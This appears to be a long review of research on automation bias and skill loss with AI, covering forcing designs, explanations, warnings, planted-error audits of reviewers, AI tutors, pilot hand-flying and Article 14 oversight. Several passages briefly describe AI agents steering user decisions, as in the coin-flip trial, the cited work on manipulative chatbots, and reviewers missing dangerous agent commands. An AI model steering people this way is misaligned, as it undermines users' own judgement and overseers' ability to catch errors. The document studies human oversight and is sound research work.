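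People don't forget fractions in ten minutes, so these experiments are poor evidence of skill loss. The participants without AI had just practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems, while many of the others had mostly copied answers. That would produce a gap even if the AI didn't affect motivation. The skipping suggests that motivation suffered too, at least in two of the experiments. Liu and colleagues think that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who rarely struggle don't find out what they can solve. Both ideas are reasonable, but the participants earned the same whether they answered or skipped. Someone with a job or an exam at stake would have more reason to keep trying.

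### How long the effects last

The studies of skilled workers cover months or years but lack good comparison groups. The trials with learners have them, but they lasted about an hour or less and tested people immediately afterwards, so it is hard to judge how large a lasting effect would be. A programmer who learned little about Trio in her first half hour may catch up over the next month as she meets new errors and has to understand them, or she may fall further behind if she hands those errors to the AI too.

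Some evidence suggests that the effects can last. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who did coursework with AI still performed worse later. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite research in which people who had relied more on satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory, and a three-year follow-up found a similar pattern. They acknowledge that cause and effect could be reversed in several of the findings they draw on. For example, people with a poor sense of direction have more reason to use satellite navigation.

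Lost skills usually come back faster than people first learned them. Margondai and colleagues accept this but argue that the delay is the real danger in work such as flying or medicine, where a person needs the skill at once. They also distinguish attention, which can recover within a session, from the underlying ability, which takes practice to rebuild. The Polish doctors may have needed only to recover their attention. The accountants had to rebuild their understanding by doing the work again. One found checking the figures by hand painstaking but said it made the whole process clearer.

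It is also unclear how well short experiments predict what happens at work. Shen and Tamkin's participants had no lasting need to know Trio, and people tend to learn more carefully when their job depends on it. But the assistant only answered questions in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents that do the whole task, since users won't have to think about what to ask. Outside the laboratory, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts of learners practise differently from older ones, in a way that fits the use of AI. Its tests make it unlikely that ability alone explains the difference, but they do not establish that AI caused it.

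### Which skills are worth keeping

Losing a skill is not always bad. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give as examples handwriting, which typing has largely replaced, and changing gear, which automatic cars do for the driver. People have limited time, and maintaining an obsolete skill leaves less of it for learning a useful one. The fear that new tools will weaken people's abilities is also old. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later generations worried about printing, calculators and search engines.

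Margondai and colleagues reply that AI differs from these technologies in three ways. It can take over judgement, whereas a calculator takes over only arithmetic. Companies often design it to keep people using it. And many systems adapt to their users, so the machine gets better at a task while the person practises it less. These are good reasons to expect AI to displace more skills than earlier tools did, but they do not show that any particular skill is worth saving.

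A more practical test is whether anyone still needs the skill to check the machine or take over from it. Most drivers don't need to be able to change gear for either purpose. Pilots still need to be able to fly without the computer, because nobody else can take over if it fails. Doctors still need to be able to recognise adenomas as long as the software misses some and they sometimes work without it.

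The accounting firm is a less obvious case. Its software seems to have made hardly any mistakes, so checking every report would have found little. The firm needed the skill only when managers replaced the program, and a few well-trained people would have been enough. But it had relied on one person to keep everyone's knowledge up to date, and that person left when that happened.

Whether it is worth maintaining a skill also depends on how quickly people would need it. Suppose a firm could have two accountants practise for 40 hours a year each, or 560 hours in total over seven years. If the team could relearn the work in 300 hours when they lost the software, letting the skill fade would be more efficient, provided clients could wait and someone caught the mistakes made in the meantime. A pilot whose airspeed readings fail needs the skill immediately and has no time to relearn it.

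Shen and Tamkin think programmers will have less need to remember the exact wording of commands and more need to read code and find errors, because people use the latter skills to oversee AI. Anthropic makes the same argument in its summary of their trial. But a skill is useful for checking only if people who have it catch errors that the machine misses, and the human testers in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands caught very few of the errors the machine missed. If that result holds for more careful programmers working on their own projects, catching dangerous commands will not be much of a reason to preserve human debugging skill. The skill would still be worth preserving for cases where the AI can't fix its own faulty code.

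Some skills matter because other skills depend on them. A calculator can add fractions, but Liu and colleagues point out that students who don't understand fractions will struggle with algebra. Cummings's account of expertise implies that employers who automate routine work may also remove the training for the harder work they still expect people to do.

Failure to gain a skill is harder to reverse than loss of one. An experienced accountant who has grown rusty can relearn the work and help colleagues meanwhile. If a whole generation of accountants has only ever used the software, the firm may have nobody left who can teach them.

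## Which designs protect independent judgement?

Even a skilled operator may not use her skill if she sees the machine's answer before she has thought about the case. Designers can explain the machine's advice, warn people that it may be wrong, or make them think about the case before showing them the advice. Employers can test whether reviewers are catching mistakes. A remedy that makes people reject bad advice may also make them reject good advice, so both effects matter.

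### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept a machine's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors before they settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice.

In one experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, the AI wrongly suggested replacing an ingredient that was not the main source of carbohydrates.

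Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs. In one, people answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, other participants saw the suggestion and explanation straight away or worked without AI. The table shows how often people found the main source of carbohydrate. The last row is estimated from the other two.

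| Meals | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion 48% of the time with forcing, compared with 64% without it. Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy they had lost by using the AI, but they would still have done much better on these meals with no AI.

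Forcing did not improve accuracy overall, which suggests people also made less use of the AI when it was right. If the estimated loss of five points is correct, forcing raises accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. The estimate is rough because small errors in the overall scores would change it a lot. A designer might accept a net loss of accuracy if following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice.

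The three forcing designs did about equally well, but they take different amounts of time. A radiologist who reads 100 scans a day and has to wait 30 seconds for advice on each would wait 50 minutes in total, although she could spend that time reading the scans. Answering before seeing the advice means working out an answer, which may take the time the machine was supposed to save. Clicking a button to see the advice takes almost no time, but a hurried person can click it immediately.

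Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain ones. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences could have been due to chance. The evidence that comfort conflicts with protection is mainly correlational. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Managers who choose the version users prefer may therefore pick one that protects those users poorly.

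Buçinca and colleagues also found mixed evidence for their worry that forcing would mostly help people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, those people got the whole two-part answer right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% could have been due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the main source of carbohydrate.

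### Newer tests of forcing

Forcing has had less success on a harder kind of judgement. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. One possible reason is that people can't see in a patient's file whether he will attack someone, the way they can see rice on a plate. Making people think may help little if they have no good way to reach the answer.

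AI agents often show users a plan before they start work, so designers can also have users answer questions about it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step, and another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered none.

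People who answered questions about assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who answered what-if questions. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions reduce over-reliance. But neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions, so the experiment doesn't show that either kind helps. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, although the group that answered them had the lowest accuracy.

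The paper's adjusted analysis contradicts its raw scores in two ways, which makes the result harder to interpret. In the adjusted analysis, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the odds of a correct review compared with people who answered no questions, although their raw accuracy was the highest of the four groups. The adjusted analysis also shows people doing better on the flawed drafts, where the raw scores show them doing worse. Both contradictions would disappear if the analysis had counted wrong reviews as right ones, but the paper does not report such a mistake.

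Researchers in Milan call designs that deliberately slow people down "frictional AI". In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2024) tested one such design on 46 students. The students solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated chatbot that was right on 13 of them. Some worked alone and others in groups of four. Some groups agreed on an answer before seeing the chatbot's, while the others saw its answer first and then talked.

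The groups that talked first were misled less often but rejected more correct advice. Their final answers were 75% correct, compared with 79% for the groups that saw the advice first and 69% for individuals. With only six groups (the paper's statistics imply seven), these differences are weak evidence. The groups that talked first also had one minute to consider the advice, while the others had two, so they may have rejected good advice for lack of time.

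In the groups that talked first, the chatbot seems to have helped more than discussion did, although Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with peers improves performance more than AI does. Combining the members' separate answers would have produced 38 errors. Discussion reduced these to 32, and a further minute with the chatbot's answer reduced them to 19. Discussion also takes a lot of working time, since four people who spend three minutes on a puzzle use 12 minutes between them.

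Committing to an answer may also have made these groups less willing to change it, as may have happened with Campagner and colleagues' radiologists. If so, a design that asks for the user's view first should also make that view easy to abandon, for example by hiding it from colleagues until the user has seen the advice.

### Showing the case for each option

A machine can also show the operator evidence for each possible answer without recommending one. In *Never Tell Me the Odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) tested this design on 16 orthopaedic doctors who looked for fractures in 18 spinal X-rays. After each diagnosis, the software showed the doctor three similar X-rays with known diagnoses. Two agreed with the doctor's answer and one contradicted it.

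The doctors' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. They changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses, 11 for the better and five for the worse, so the improvement could easily have been chance. Software that gives no verdict can't mislead doctors with a wrong one, but it also can't directly flag their mistakes. Showing them two cases that supported their diagnosis and one that contradicted it may even have made them more confident in wrong answers.

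Other versions are only proposals so far. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that before a consequential step, an agent should sometimes offer the user several options instead of asking them to approve one. They also suggest that it ask questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" These ideas suit decisions like those in the coin-flip trial, where either option was defensible.

The experiments above can't show whether such designs would work there, because they all used tasks with right answers or known errors. Researchers could repeat the coin-flip trial with an agent that makes the best case for each option, and measure how far its 72-point influence falls. They would also need to vary which case comes first, since an agent could still steer people through the order or quality of its arguments.

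### Why explanations can backfire

Seeing a machine's reasons does not guarantee that an operator will spot the bad ones. Buçinca and colleagues' participants received an explanation with every suggestion, but with the plain designs they found the right ingredient in only 8% of meals when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that people rarely study each explanation and may instead take its presence as a sign that the machine is competent.

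*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports five studies on when explanations work. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of being right. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they made the AI's mistake obvious, and larger payments for correct answers also reduced it. According to *AI Watchdog*, the explanations helped only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

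A completed sudoku takes a minute or two to check but much longer to solve. By contrast, when a machine predicts that a borrower will default, an explanation doesn't make the prediction much easier to check. The explanation may list the borrower's low income and short credit history, but a loan officer who wants to know whether those facts justify the prediction still has to assess the borrower independently.

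This may also be why hiding part of an answer is not always a good way to make people think. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions, which give people more to check, reduced it further.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked at how explanations might do harm. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, then showed them an AI's answer and let them reconsider. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers had altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time. Over the 12 cars, the average participant changed one right answer to a wrong one and corrected 0.6 wrong answers.

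Participants who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how this impression was related to following wrong advice.

| Link between seeing the AI as transparent and following wrong advice | Estimated strength |
|---|---|
| Direct link | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI more responsible for the result | +0.217 |
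| Total | +0.173 |

In the direct link, people who understand the AI better follow less of its bad advice, as designers hope. But people who thought they understood it also trusted it more and felt less responsible for the outcome, and these two links together outweighed the direct one. The total link with following correct advice was almost the same as the total link with following bad advice, at +0.174. So people who found the AI transparent followed more of its advice, whether right or wrong.

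The study is weaker evidence that explanations caused any harm. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, but they couldn't assign people's impressions of the AI. They measured those impressions after the task, so people who had often followed the AI might have described it as clear and competent to justify doing so. The correlation between seeing explanations and following wrong advice was only 0.105, which could be due to chance in a group of 200.

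Many experiments on explanations may also exaggerate how prone professionals are to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found none tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Five of the nine that found it used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earn more by finishing quickly. Professionals may need these remedies less, but may gain less from them than the online workers did.

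### What warnings change

Warning people that a machine makes mistakes is cheaper than redesigning it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants played doctors who diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. It was always wrong on the ten samples with one 60–40 mix of colours and right on all the others. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

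The table shows how often people misclassified samples with the mix that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two similar versions.

| Experiment | What participants read first | Errors with the AI on | Errors in the final, unaided phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 175 students | The AI is wrong 20% of the time | 13% | 7% |
| | The AI is right 80% of the time | 20% | 13% |
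| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Second, 198 adults | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third, 243 adults | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | The same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, Vicente and Matute described the AI's accuracy in two equivalent ways, and they conclude that it is better to stress the errors. People who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time made the fewest errors, but not significantly fewer than those who read that it was right 80% of the time. The second experiment gives better support for warnings in general, because a warning with no figures cut errors by almost half.

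The third experiment repeated the second and got a much less encouraging result. While the AI was on, people who had read the warning made almost as many errors as people who had not, and about eight times as many as people who worked without AI. The warning may have helped more once the AI was off. Compared with people who had never used the AI, the unwarned group then did worse, while the warned group did not differ significantly. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that warnings stop people from learning the machine's bias, but the evidence is weak because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

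Many people evidently knew that the AI made mistakes but still accepted some that they could have spotted by looking at the sample, so lack of awareness doesn't seem to explain why they followed it. More than 80% of the AI users in the third experiment said they had noticed errors, whether or not they had read the warning. Those who had noticed errors estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 17%. The students in Skitka and colleagues' flight experiment behaved similarly, despite a similar warning.

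The warnings barely reduced people's use of correct advice. In the third experiment, the error rate on the opposite colour mix was 5% with AI and the warning, 3% with AI but no warning, and 13% without AI. But the task was easy. A warning could make people reject more good advice when they depend on the machine for answers they couldn't work out themselves.

### What Article 14 can achieve

These results matter for Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the Act requires that overseers be able to notice anomalies, interpret the system's output, override it and stay alert to automation bias. The last of these may be the easiest to meet formally, because a company can put a warning in the manual or on the screen. Vicente and Matute's third experiment suggests that such a warning may change little while the system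 is running.

Article 14 asks for awareness of automation bias itself, but the warnings in the experiments were about the AI's mistakes. A warning about the bias might work better, although people who know they are prone to a bias don't necessarily notice it in a particular decision. Awareness isn't enough on its own, but it is still useful, since an operator who thinks a machine can't fail has no reason to check it.

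Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need. Mitchell and colleagues add that governance frameworks barely address whether people can realistically meet the requirements each time they make a decision. Regulators could address both complaints by asking for evidence of what overseers do, which would be harder to satisfy with a written policy alone. For example, a company might have to show what share of known errors its staff catch under their normal workload.

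### Planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues propose collecting such evidence by planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether reviewers find them. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands worked much the same way. If a reviewer misses too many planted errors, her employer can give her a break, move her to other work or retrain her.

By planting errors, a firm can estimate how many real ones a reviewer misses, which it can't learn from her approval rate. Suppose it plants 20 errors among 1,000 invoices and she catches 12, or 60%. If she also finds nine real errors, there were probably about 15 real errors, so she missed about six.

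The calculation assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. This is difficult to ensure, because the firm can only plant mistakes that someone has thought of. The result is also imprecise. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. To measure it to within ten points either way, the firm would have to plant more than 90 errors, then remove every one she missed before the invoices went out. Reviewers who come across mistakes more often may also pay more attention, so the test could overstate how careful they normally are.

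Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long people spend on each review, how often they disagree with the agent and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous. A reviewer may speed up because she has stopped reading or because she has learned the job, and she may disagree less because the agent has improved.

They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge people's performance. They also warn of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. A reviewer whose bonus depends on reading time can leave the page open while she does something else. If the bonus depends on overrides, she can reject sound work, and if it depends on catching planted errors, she can look only for the kind her employer tends to plant. Reporting results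 for whole teams would reduce the pressure on individuals, but it would also hide who needs a rest.

### Separate reviewers and better incentives

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who benefit when an AI's output is approved should not review it, because they have a reason to approve whatever the machine produces. For example, a salesperson who earns a commission on each loan should not check the AI's credit assessments.

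Separating the roles removes that conflict of interest but doesn't guarantee a second opinion. In Skitka's flight experiment, pairs missed about as much as individuals. A second reviewer is more likely to add something if she records her own answer before she sees the machine's or her colleague's. She also shouldn't get that answer from the same AI.

Mitchell and colleagues would also reward careful review and stop setting targets for the volume of work. The evidence on whether incentives help is mixed. Larger payments reduced over-reliance in the 2022 studies of explanations, but holding pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference in Mosier and colleagues' experiment. Rewards are also easier to arrange in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the right answers. An employer who doesn't know the answers may have to reward staff for catching planted errors,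 which gives staff a reason to game the test.

### Comparing the remedies

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies, since each addresses a different weakness. But adding more does not always help. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people who answered both kinds of question were no more accurate than those who only looked for assumptions. The table compares the remedies separately.

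| Remedy | Evidence that it reduces harm from bad advice | Cost in time | Effect on use of correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first, waiting or asking for advice | Moderate: worked on meals, but similar designs failed on violence risk | From one click to the time needed to work out an answer | Probably a small loss |
| Questions about an AI's plan | Weak: no clear gain over asking nothing | A few questions for each plan | No significant change |
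| Group discussion before advice | Weak: very few groups | Several people's time on each case | More correct advice rejected |
| Evidence for each answer, with no verdict | Weak: small gain that could be chance | Time to study the extra cases | No verdict to accept or reject |
| Explanations | Moderate if checking is easy, poor otherwise | Reading time | May increase it |
| Warnings | Mixed: a general warning worked once, then failed in a repeat | A few seconds | Little change on an easy task |
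| Planted errors | Proposed: can reveal poor review, but not shown to improve it | Time to create, review and remove them | Unknown |
| Separate reviewers | Proposed: pairs did no better than individuals in one experiment | A second person's time | Unknown |
| Rewards for careful review | Mixed: payments helped, accountability did not | More time on each review | Unknown |

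## Which designs and training preserve skill and memory?

A design that stops operators from accepting a wrong answer may not preserve their ability to find the right one without help. People keep a skill by using it, and many aids are useful because they do that work for them. Designers can try to make aids that teach while they help, and employers can set aside time for people to work without them.

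### What a finished answer takes away

People learn a skill by attempting a task, finding out where they went wrong and trying again. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) summarises the research on this cycle. The attempt exposes what a learner doesn't know, so feedback can address that specific gap. People also remember an answer better if they had to recall it or work it out than if they only read it.

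Suppose a trainee accountant has to calculate how much value a van loses this year. If she tries it and uses the wrong rate, the correct figure shows her that she has forgotten a rule. If software gives her the figure first, she doesn't try to recall the rule or do the calculation, so she has no answer of her own to check and never finds out that she would have got it wrong.

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, go further and argue that studying finished work is no substitute for attempting, failing and revising. They are probably right about the final skill, since nobody learns to paint only by looking at paintings. But help doesn't always get in the way, and in some of the experiments below it improved learning.

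*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that users misremember what they created with AI and what they created without it. This is a failure of source memory, which is memory for where something came from. People normally recognise material they produced themselves better than material they only read or heard, but they have fewer cues to go on when all of it looks alike. They can forget who wrote a paragraph and still remember what it said. However, someone who remembers the machine's work as her own could easily overestimate what she can do alone.

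### Tutors that hold back the answer

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared two kinds of AI help among nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. The students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others had a version that used teachers' input to give hints instead of answers, as Knowledge at Wharton describes. A control group had only textbooks and notes. All the students later took an exam without AI.

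| Help during practice | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gives hints | 127% higher | About the same |

These percentages are relative. If the control group had averaged 40 out of 100 in both the practice and the exam, the chatbot group would have scored about 59 in practice and 33 in the exam. The hints largely prevented the harm. Students who received them learned no more than students with a textbook, even though their practice grades had more than doubled. A teacher or manager who judged either tool by the work people produced with it would have been badly misled about how much they had learned.

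In a university course on mathematical proof, AI support also led to better homework without better exam results. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students randomly assigned earlier access to AI support scored 2.56 points higher on homework than the others. On the next exam, which they took without AI, they averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, a difference that could easily be chance.

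*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students who could use AI in a study session scored about a quarter of a standard deviation (SD, a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher on the first test than those who could not. The gain later faded. Students with AI access were also more likely to break the rules on that test, so some of the gain may not have come from learning.

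Asher and colleagues tested whether a tutor helps more by explaining a mistake or by getting the learner to correct it. They recruited 400 American adults who couldn't write an equation for a simple fencing problem, and gave them three practice problems. After each attempt, one group saw the correct answer, another saw a standard explanation, and a third saw an explanation that an AI model had tailored to their error. A fourth group talked to an AI tutor that asked leading questions until they found the answer themselves or ran out of turns.

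The tutor guided people to the right answer after 131 of their 206 errors. On harder versions of the practised problems, people who used it scored nine percentage points (0.24 SD) higher than those who read explanations. The nine-point difference is more credible because Asher and colleagues had predicted that the tutor would not improve learning, but it only just reached statistical significance. The tutor's group did no better on two questions that went beyond what they had practised. Tailored explanations did no better than standard ones, and neither reliably beat showing the correct answer alone.

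The tutor also took 13.3 minutes, compared with about seven for the explanations. At their pace, the explanation groups could have done nearly three more problems in the extra time. A fairer test would have given them those problems, since practice with simple feedback may teach just as much per minute. But the tutor's group found the session less frustrating and more interesting, which could matter a lot if people are free to stop.

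### Whether students use the tutor

A tutor that works in an experiment can still fail in a school if students ignore it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The researchers randomly assigned whole grades to practise on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, some of which used other software.

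The programme, which included the AI tutor Khanmigo, raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. This is about the same gain as from practice on the same website without the AI, and far less than the roughly 0.3 SD typical of human tutoring. Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the median student used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how well the tutor teaches students who talk to it.

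Students used AI much more when teachers built lessons around it. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial that Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI ran with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, students in half of the classes worked in pairs with Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which mostly responds with questions, in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons. The teacher introduced each topic and led a discussion afterwards. These classes gained 0.26 SD more than the others (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49).

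The lessons also introduced tablets or computers, pair work and a new routine, so the AI may not have caused all of the improvement. Google was testing its own product, although it hired another organisation to write and run the tests. Students who were already good at mathematics gained most, which is a concern if the aim is to help those who are behind.

Other trials compared AI tutors with human ones. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM team and the education company Eedi had human tutors vet each message that an AI drafted for 165 British students. After these sessions, students solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% after sessions with human tutors alone. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring among 2,383 people preparing for an American graduate admissions test. So AI can teach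 well if it gets people to do the work. These results may not carry over to the workplace, though, because most employees use AI to finish a task rather than to learn.

### Designs that leave the answer available

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested ways to reduce reliance on AI while leaving its answers available, because an employer can hardly give staff a tool that doesn't give answers. In their experiment, 704 people in Britain practised ten fraction problems and then took a test without AI. During practice, the assistant gave guidance by default and the full answer only on request.

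After each problem, some participants saw a short note on how much of the work the assistant had done, what that meant for their practice and what to notice about their own understanding. Psychologists call this metacognitive feedback because it concerns people's thinking about their own thinking. Other participants earned fewer points for a correct answer the more help they had asked for, and another group had both the notes and the point reductions.

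| Help during practice | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Correct on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

The two groups with feedback averaged about 66% on the test, and the two AI groups without it about 60%. Feedback multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, but the confidence interval ran from 0.98 to 2.33. The result was significant only because Maier and colleagues had preregistered a one-sided test. Even if the effect is real, feedback only raised scores to about the level of people who had practised without AI.

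The points made people use the assistant less without improving their scores. They may have discouraged people from asking for hints as well as answers. The points had no cash value, so this was a weak test of incentives. The assistant's default may have mattered as much as either remedy. Among people who had the AI alone, fewer than 40% ever asked for a full answer, and the group did not do significantly worse on the test than people without AI. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, most AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and the AI group did worse.

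A tool can also teach while it recommends an answer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) had 628 people choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. A contrastive explanation compares the machine's choice with the one the person would probably have made, whereas most explanations list reasons for the machine's choice.

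The researchers trained a model on the answers of people who had done the task unaided, so that it could predict what most people would choose. If a character wants to lose weight, the AI might recommend running while the model predicts that most people would pick Pilates. The software finds where the two differ, and a language model explains that running is cardio exercise, which helps with weight loss, and Pilates is not. Participants made 14 choices with this kind of help and then five without it.

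| Help during the task | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 56% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own recorded choice | 57% | 43% |

People who saw the predicted contrast did 0.35 SD better without the AI than people who saw ordinary reasons. The two groups were about equally accurate while using it. Those who saw the predicted contrast didn't have to answer first, and they felt more competent than people who had recorded an answer and then seen the AI criticise it.

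But when the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. Learning more about the task evidently didn't make them check the AI, at least within one session. Buçinca and colleagues also tested people straight afterwards, on a task with simple facts to learn. A specialist's likely mistakes would be harder to predict, and she would learn less from hearing about them.

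### What aviation asks of pilots

Experienced workers mostly need to keep a skill they already have, and the aviation industry has thought about this the longest. The FAA issued notices on manual flying in 2013 and 2017, according to Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…*. In its current guidance to airlines, *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA holds every pilot responsible for being "fully capable of manually flying the aircraft" and recommends that airlines identify suitable opportunities for pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights.

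In a passage that bLizZuE quotes in *AC 120-123*, a thread on a pilots' forum, the FAA encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically. It also wants them to practise with different parts of the automation switched off. That is sensible, because the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had more trouble with one mixture of hand flying and automation than with basic instruments alone.

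The circular is not legally binding, and each airline decides what counts as a suitable opportunity for practice. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, recommended that airlines first formally assess the risks of practising on passenger flights. An airline that found few safe opportunities could follow the guidance and still give its pilots little practice.

In the studies described earlier, people who lacked recent practice had more trouble with navigation and procedures than with controlling the aircraft. This suggests that airlines should spend less practice time on steering and more on navigating, recalling procedures and diagnosing faults. The evidence doesn't establish how much of this practice is enough, or whether pilots need it every month or every year. More repetition may not be enough, since refresher courses in diagnosing instrument faults made no visible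 difference to the pilots Casner and colleagues studied.

Simulators let pilots rehearse failures that are too rare or dangerous to practise in the air, but the exercise has to resemble the real problem. The Air France 447 crew had practised for both stalls and a loss of speed readings, but in much simpler exercises than the emergency they faced. A more useful session would begin without warning and include the misleading alerts. In a helpful step, European regulators plan to approve simulators by what each can train people to do instead of by device category, according to Halldale's *Task to Tool*.

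Another option is rotation, where staff take turns doing the work without the machine so that the skill doesn't depend on one person, as it largely did at the accounting firm described earlier. But this may not be enough by itself. The Polish endoscopists regularly worked without AI, and their unaided detection rate still fell, although the software may not have been the cause.

Researchers in medicine and software do not seem to have tested anything comparable to scheduled manual practice. The Polish centres did not switch their software off to preserve skill, and they had no comparison group that used it all the time. The trials with programmers tested how people learn something new, not how they keep what they know. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose that organisations regularly test staff with the AI switched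 off and track how their scores change. They tried the idea only in a computer simulation, which can't show whether it would work with real staff.

### An example of a practice schedule

Suppose eight engineers run a payments service and use an AI agent every day. They rarely need to write code by hand, but when the service fails and the agent can't fix it, one of them has to find the cause quickly, so that is the skill to protect. The numbers below are illustrative, because no study has established the right ones.

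| Part of the schedule | Rule |
|---|---|
| Practice | Every two weeks, each engineer spends 90 minutes diagnosing past failures without AI, then compares the answer with the known cause |
| Test | Every three months, each engineer gets five unfamiliar failures, with 30 minutes for each |
| Standard | Find the cause of at least four |
| After one failed test | Retest within two weeks, using new cases |
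| After a failed retest | Four sessions with a colleague, and no solo emergency duty until the engineer passes |
| If three or more engineers fail the retest | Review the practice sessions and how the team uses the agent |

The team should run the first test before it adopts the agent, or it won't know later whether anyone's skills have declined. It should base the standard on what the job requires in an emergency, so an engineer who used to find every cause and now finds four in five may still be good enough.

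The retest is necessary because five cases are too few for one test to be reliable. An engineer who can diagnose 90% of failures would fail the test about 8% of the time, but would fail both the test and the retest less than 1% of the time. One who can diagnose only 60% would pass the first test about a third of the time, but over four quarters she would have a 90% chance of failing both a test and its retest at least once.

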